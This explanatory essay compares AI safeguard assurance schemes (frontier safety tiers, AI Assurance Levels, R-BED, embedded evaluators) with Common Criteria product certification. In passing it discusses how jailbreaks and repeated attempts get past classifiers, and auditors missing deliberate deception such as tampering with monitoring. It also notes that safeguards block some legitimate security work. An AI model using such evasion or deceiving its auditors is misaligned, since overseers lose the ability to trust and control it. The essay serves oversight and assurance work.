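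GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model at the Critical level, which it reached in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), this means that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company therefore strengthened its protections before the September release by training Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably and adding monitoring that can stop activity that looks unauthorised.

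Such safeguards have drawbacks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admits the limits also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses to fix their own vulnerabilities. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the new monitoring's computing overhead at about 20%.

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* worked in a similar way. Once a model passed a capability threshold, Anthropic could deploy it only with a stronger set of safeguards, called ASL-3, and after checking that it did not need stronger ones still. In 2024, Anthropic planned four layers for this set:

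- rules on who can use the model with adjusted safeguards
- classifiers, which are AI models that screen requests and answers as they appear
- slower and more detailed monitoring afterwards
- detection and rapid repair of jailbreaks, which are ways around the safeguards

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now also publishes Risk Reports on all its deployed models.

### Strong safeguards and thorough checks

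These tiers describe how dangerous a model is and how strong its safeguards must be. An EAL describes how thoroughly a laboratory checked a product, although its AVA_VAN grade also sets a minimum level of attack the product must withstand. "Critical" is therefore not the AI equivalent of EAL7. A developer could put strong safeguards on a Critical model and let nobody outside the company test them, or experts could spend a year studying a weak filter.

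*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), the nearest equivalent to EALs. Brundage works at AVERI, an institute that promotes outside audits of AI companies.

| Level | Time and access | Estimated cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to the model and some internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
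| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, safety documents and staff | $1 million or more | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Completely new methods of evasion |

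Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered the top two levels not yet feasible.

Like the EALs, these levels are based on the assumption that more access and effort bring more confidence, and they don't predict how much misuse will follow. But an auditor could conclude at a high AAL that a company's safeguards are very poor, whereas a product that fails a Common Criteria evaluation gets no certificate. Under the proposal, companies can fix problems before the auditors publish, so most published conclusions would probably still be favourable.

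Two other proposals mix the scales. *R-BED* (2026) grades each safeguard from L0 to L3. At L0 the safeguard exists, and at L1 somebody has reviewed its design. At L2 its measured effectiveness meets a threshold the developer set in advance, and at L3 an independent party has verified the measurements. A safeguard that misses its threshold stays at L1, so an L1 grade can mean either that nobody has measured the safeguard or that it did badly.

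*R-BED* also requires using the cautious end of each estimate. Suppose a classifier misses 2 of 1,000 harmful test requests, a rate of 0.2%. With so few misses, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.6% (the upper 95% bound). If the threshold for L2 is 0.5%, the classifier does not reach it.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) sets out four ratings. The lowest means that the assessors did not get enough access, and the second lowest means that they had enough access but the system fell short of basic industry expectations. The assessors rate each stage of the system's life, and the worst stage determines the overall rating. A developer therefore cannot make up for one neglected stage with good ratings on the others, but a buyer who sees the lowest rating learns nothing about how safe the system is.

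### Patel on evaluating AI products

Few people have compared AI assurance directly with the Common Criteria. Brundage and colleagues draw lessons from aviation, financial auditing, penetration testing and product testing. Patel starts from the Common Criteria and concludes that its current methods do not fit AI components.

His main reason is that a Protection Profile works through lists, such as a product's encryption options. An AI model's behaviour is a learned function with no such list, and Patel finds it unclear what a requirement for a classifier should state. The model also becomes a new version whenever its developer changes the weights, the numbers it learned in training. Its typical failures, such as mistakes on inputs designed to mislead it, have to be discovered and cannot be specified beforehand.

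Hosted software adds another difficulty, because customers have no configuration to set up. The vendor runs the only copy and changes it continually. Patel considers certifying the process that produces each version, with spot checks, or certifying a small stable core and accepting changes around it. Either option would make a certificate mean less than it does now, and he thinks no scheme could use either yet.

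He bases this on the public record and the structure of the standard, not on laboratory work on AI, but the problem he identifies is real. The obvious replacement for a list is a statistical claim, such as that a classifier misses no more than 0.2% of harmful requests. That rate is a poor measure of protection against a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 0.2% chance of success, 1,000 attempts would have about an 86% chance of producing at least one success. Real attackers also learn from their failures. A low miss rate therefore protects best when the provider notices repeated attempts and blocks the account.

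### Versions, scope and the choice of assessor

Like the flaw in the firewall's login page, a jailbreak takes much less effort to use once somebody has published it. An unchanged safeguard may therefore fail a test today that it passed last month.

Developers also change their models much faster than vendors change firewalls. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each conclusion list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and lapse automatically when one changes. At AAL-2, auditors would use statistical signatures to confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. The Common Criteria has no such routine check, and the Hikvision cameras' certificate is valid for five years. But AI auditors still have no agreed rule for how large a change should trigger a new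 review.

AI developers define the scope of their own promises, much as vendors write their own Security Targets. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to match more closely the danger it had in mind, and in July it replaced that version of the policy with version 3.4. Constantin reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after Astra had come close to the Critical threshold. OpenAI did not avoid the threshold, since it placed Astra at the Critical level two weeks later. Such changes may well be improvements, but outsiders cannot easily tell an improvement from a lower standard.

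AAL audits would deal with scope better than a higher EAL does. They cover the company's organisation as well as its models, and at AAL-3 auditors could examine any area that concerned them. The wider scope matters because a model can cause harm before its release, which is why OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

The conflict of interest between vendors and laboratories also has a counterpart in AI auditing. Brundage and colleagues note that letting companies choose their auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries. At AAL-3, they want someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor. Anthropic has taken a smaller step. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request outside reviews of the Risk Reports, and the company's choice of reviewers needs the Trust's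 approval. This limits management's freedom to pick a lenient reviewer, but the company still makes the initial choice.

### Repairs and visible misuse

When Roche published EUCLEAK, owners of older YubiKeys could not update them. A company that hosts an AI model can change the model's safeguards without customers having to install anything. In 2024, Anthropic planned to retrain its classifiers quickly after discovering a jailbreak and, if that took too long, to strengthen the model's instructions in the meantime. The speed of repair may therefore matter as much as the number of weaknesses, and an assessor could measure that speed by reporting a new jailbreak and timing the response. Central repair doesn't work for models that anyone can download, because users can keep the old version or remove its safeguards.

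AI providers can also see some attempts at misuse, while a chip maker has no comparable view of what thieves do with its cards. Anthropic reports on its *Security* page that over eight months its threat intelligence team identified and disrupted operations that tried to use its model Claude for malicious activity.

However, like the KEV catalogue, these observations include only what somebody noticed. If the number of disrupted operations doubles, misuse may have increased or the monitoring may have improved. An assessor could separate the two by secretly sending a known number of test attempts and checking how many the provider detects. If the provider detects 80 of 100 test attempts and 400 real ones, the real total is probably around 500, provided the test attempts are as easy to notice as real ones.

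### Few models and rare harms

The sec-certs study's results were hard to interpret even with thousands of certificates. A similar study of AI safeguards would have fewer independent cases, because only a few companies build the most capable models and one company's models often share safeguards. Ten models behind the same classifier provide little more evidence about that classifier than one does, much as several FortiOS certificates describe the same code.

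The most serious harms are also too rare to count. Suppose developers run ten models with a certain tier of safeguards for two years each, and nobody uses any of them to carry out a biological attack. That gives 20 model-years without an attack. Even if the true risk were 14% per model per year, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no attacks (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). To rule out a risk above 0.1% per model per year with 95% confidence, developers would need about 3,000 model-years without an attack. The calculation assumes that the years are independent and the risk stays constant, and neither is likely when models improve every few months.

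A record without catastrophes therefore cannot show that one tier prevents more of them than another. Researchers can instead measure more frequent problems, such as successful jailbreaks in tests and harmful requests that classifiers miss, and how long they take to fix. These measures are useful only if they are related to the rare harm. For example, a classifier that stops thousands of careless requests may still fail against the one team capable of using the answer.

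### A safeguard test and an AVA_VAN rating

A test that Anthropic completed in October 2026 shows how AI safeguard evaluations differ from a Common Criteria rating. Anthropic already ran bug bounties, which pay outsiders who find jailbreaks. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it set a goal of building an internal method that could find ways past its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the bounty participants together. It then compared an automated system with bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September.

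Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* describes a comparison between an automated system and human bounty submissions in 24 cases, covering eight challenges for each of three generations of classifiers. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 cases and tied it in the other. It finished in 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had stayed open for weeks or months.

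This test measured how good the search for weaknesses was, not how strong the classifiers were. The system could have won 23 of 24 comparisons whether the weaknesses it found were severe or minor. An AVA_VAN rating would depend on how much effort each successful attack took. The test had no pass mark for the classifiers, so it would not by itself raise them to L2 in *R-BED*, where the threshold must measure how effective the safeguard itself is.

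Under the Common Criteria scoring table, an attack found by a fast search can still rate as difficult. Cutting the work from a month to two days lowers the time score from four points to one. But outsiders do not have Anthropic's system, so an evaluator might count it as bespoke equipment, which adds seven points. If someone released a similar tool, those seven points would no longer apply.

The system attacked three generations of classifiers on the same eight challenges, which comes close to the equal search effort required for a fair comparison of products. This design could answer a question that the Common Criteria record leaves open. Anthropic plans a fuller technical report, and if it gives the results for each generation, readers could see whether newer classifiers were harder to get past.

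### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

The newest arrangements at AI companies give some outside assessors broader access than a Common Criteria laboratory has, and the right to publish.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic, which he leads, has begun working with embedded evaluators who have employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, have this access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited publishing rights.

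OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

An embedded assessor can follow a problem from one model to the next, while a laboratory's work normally ends with the certificate. Readers can also learn about remaining weaknesses, which a Common Criteria laboratory records only in its unpublished report. However, redactions may remove the most informative evidence about a safeguard, because that evidence may also be the most useful to an attacker.

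In other respects, Common Criteria laboratories work under stricter rules than AI assessors. They are accredited, follow a common method and have their work reviewed by a national scheme. AI assessors work under agreements with the companies, so two of them could examine similar safeguards in different ways and reach conclusions that can't be compared. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting AI auditors and setting up a separate body that would inspect their work and could revoke their accreditation.
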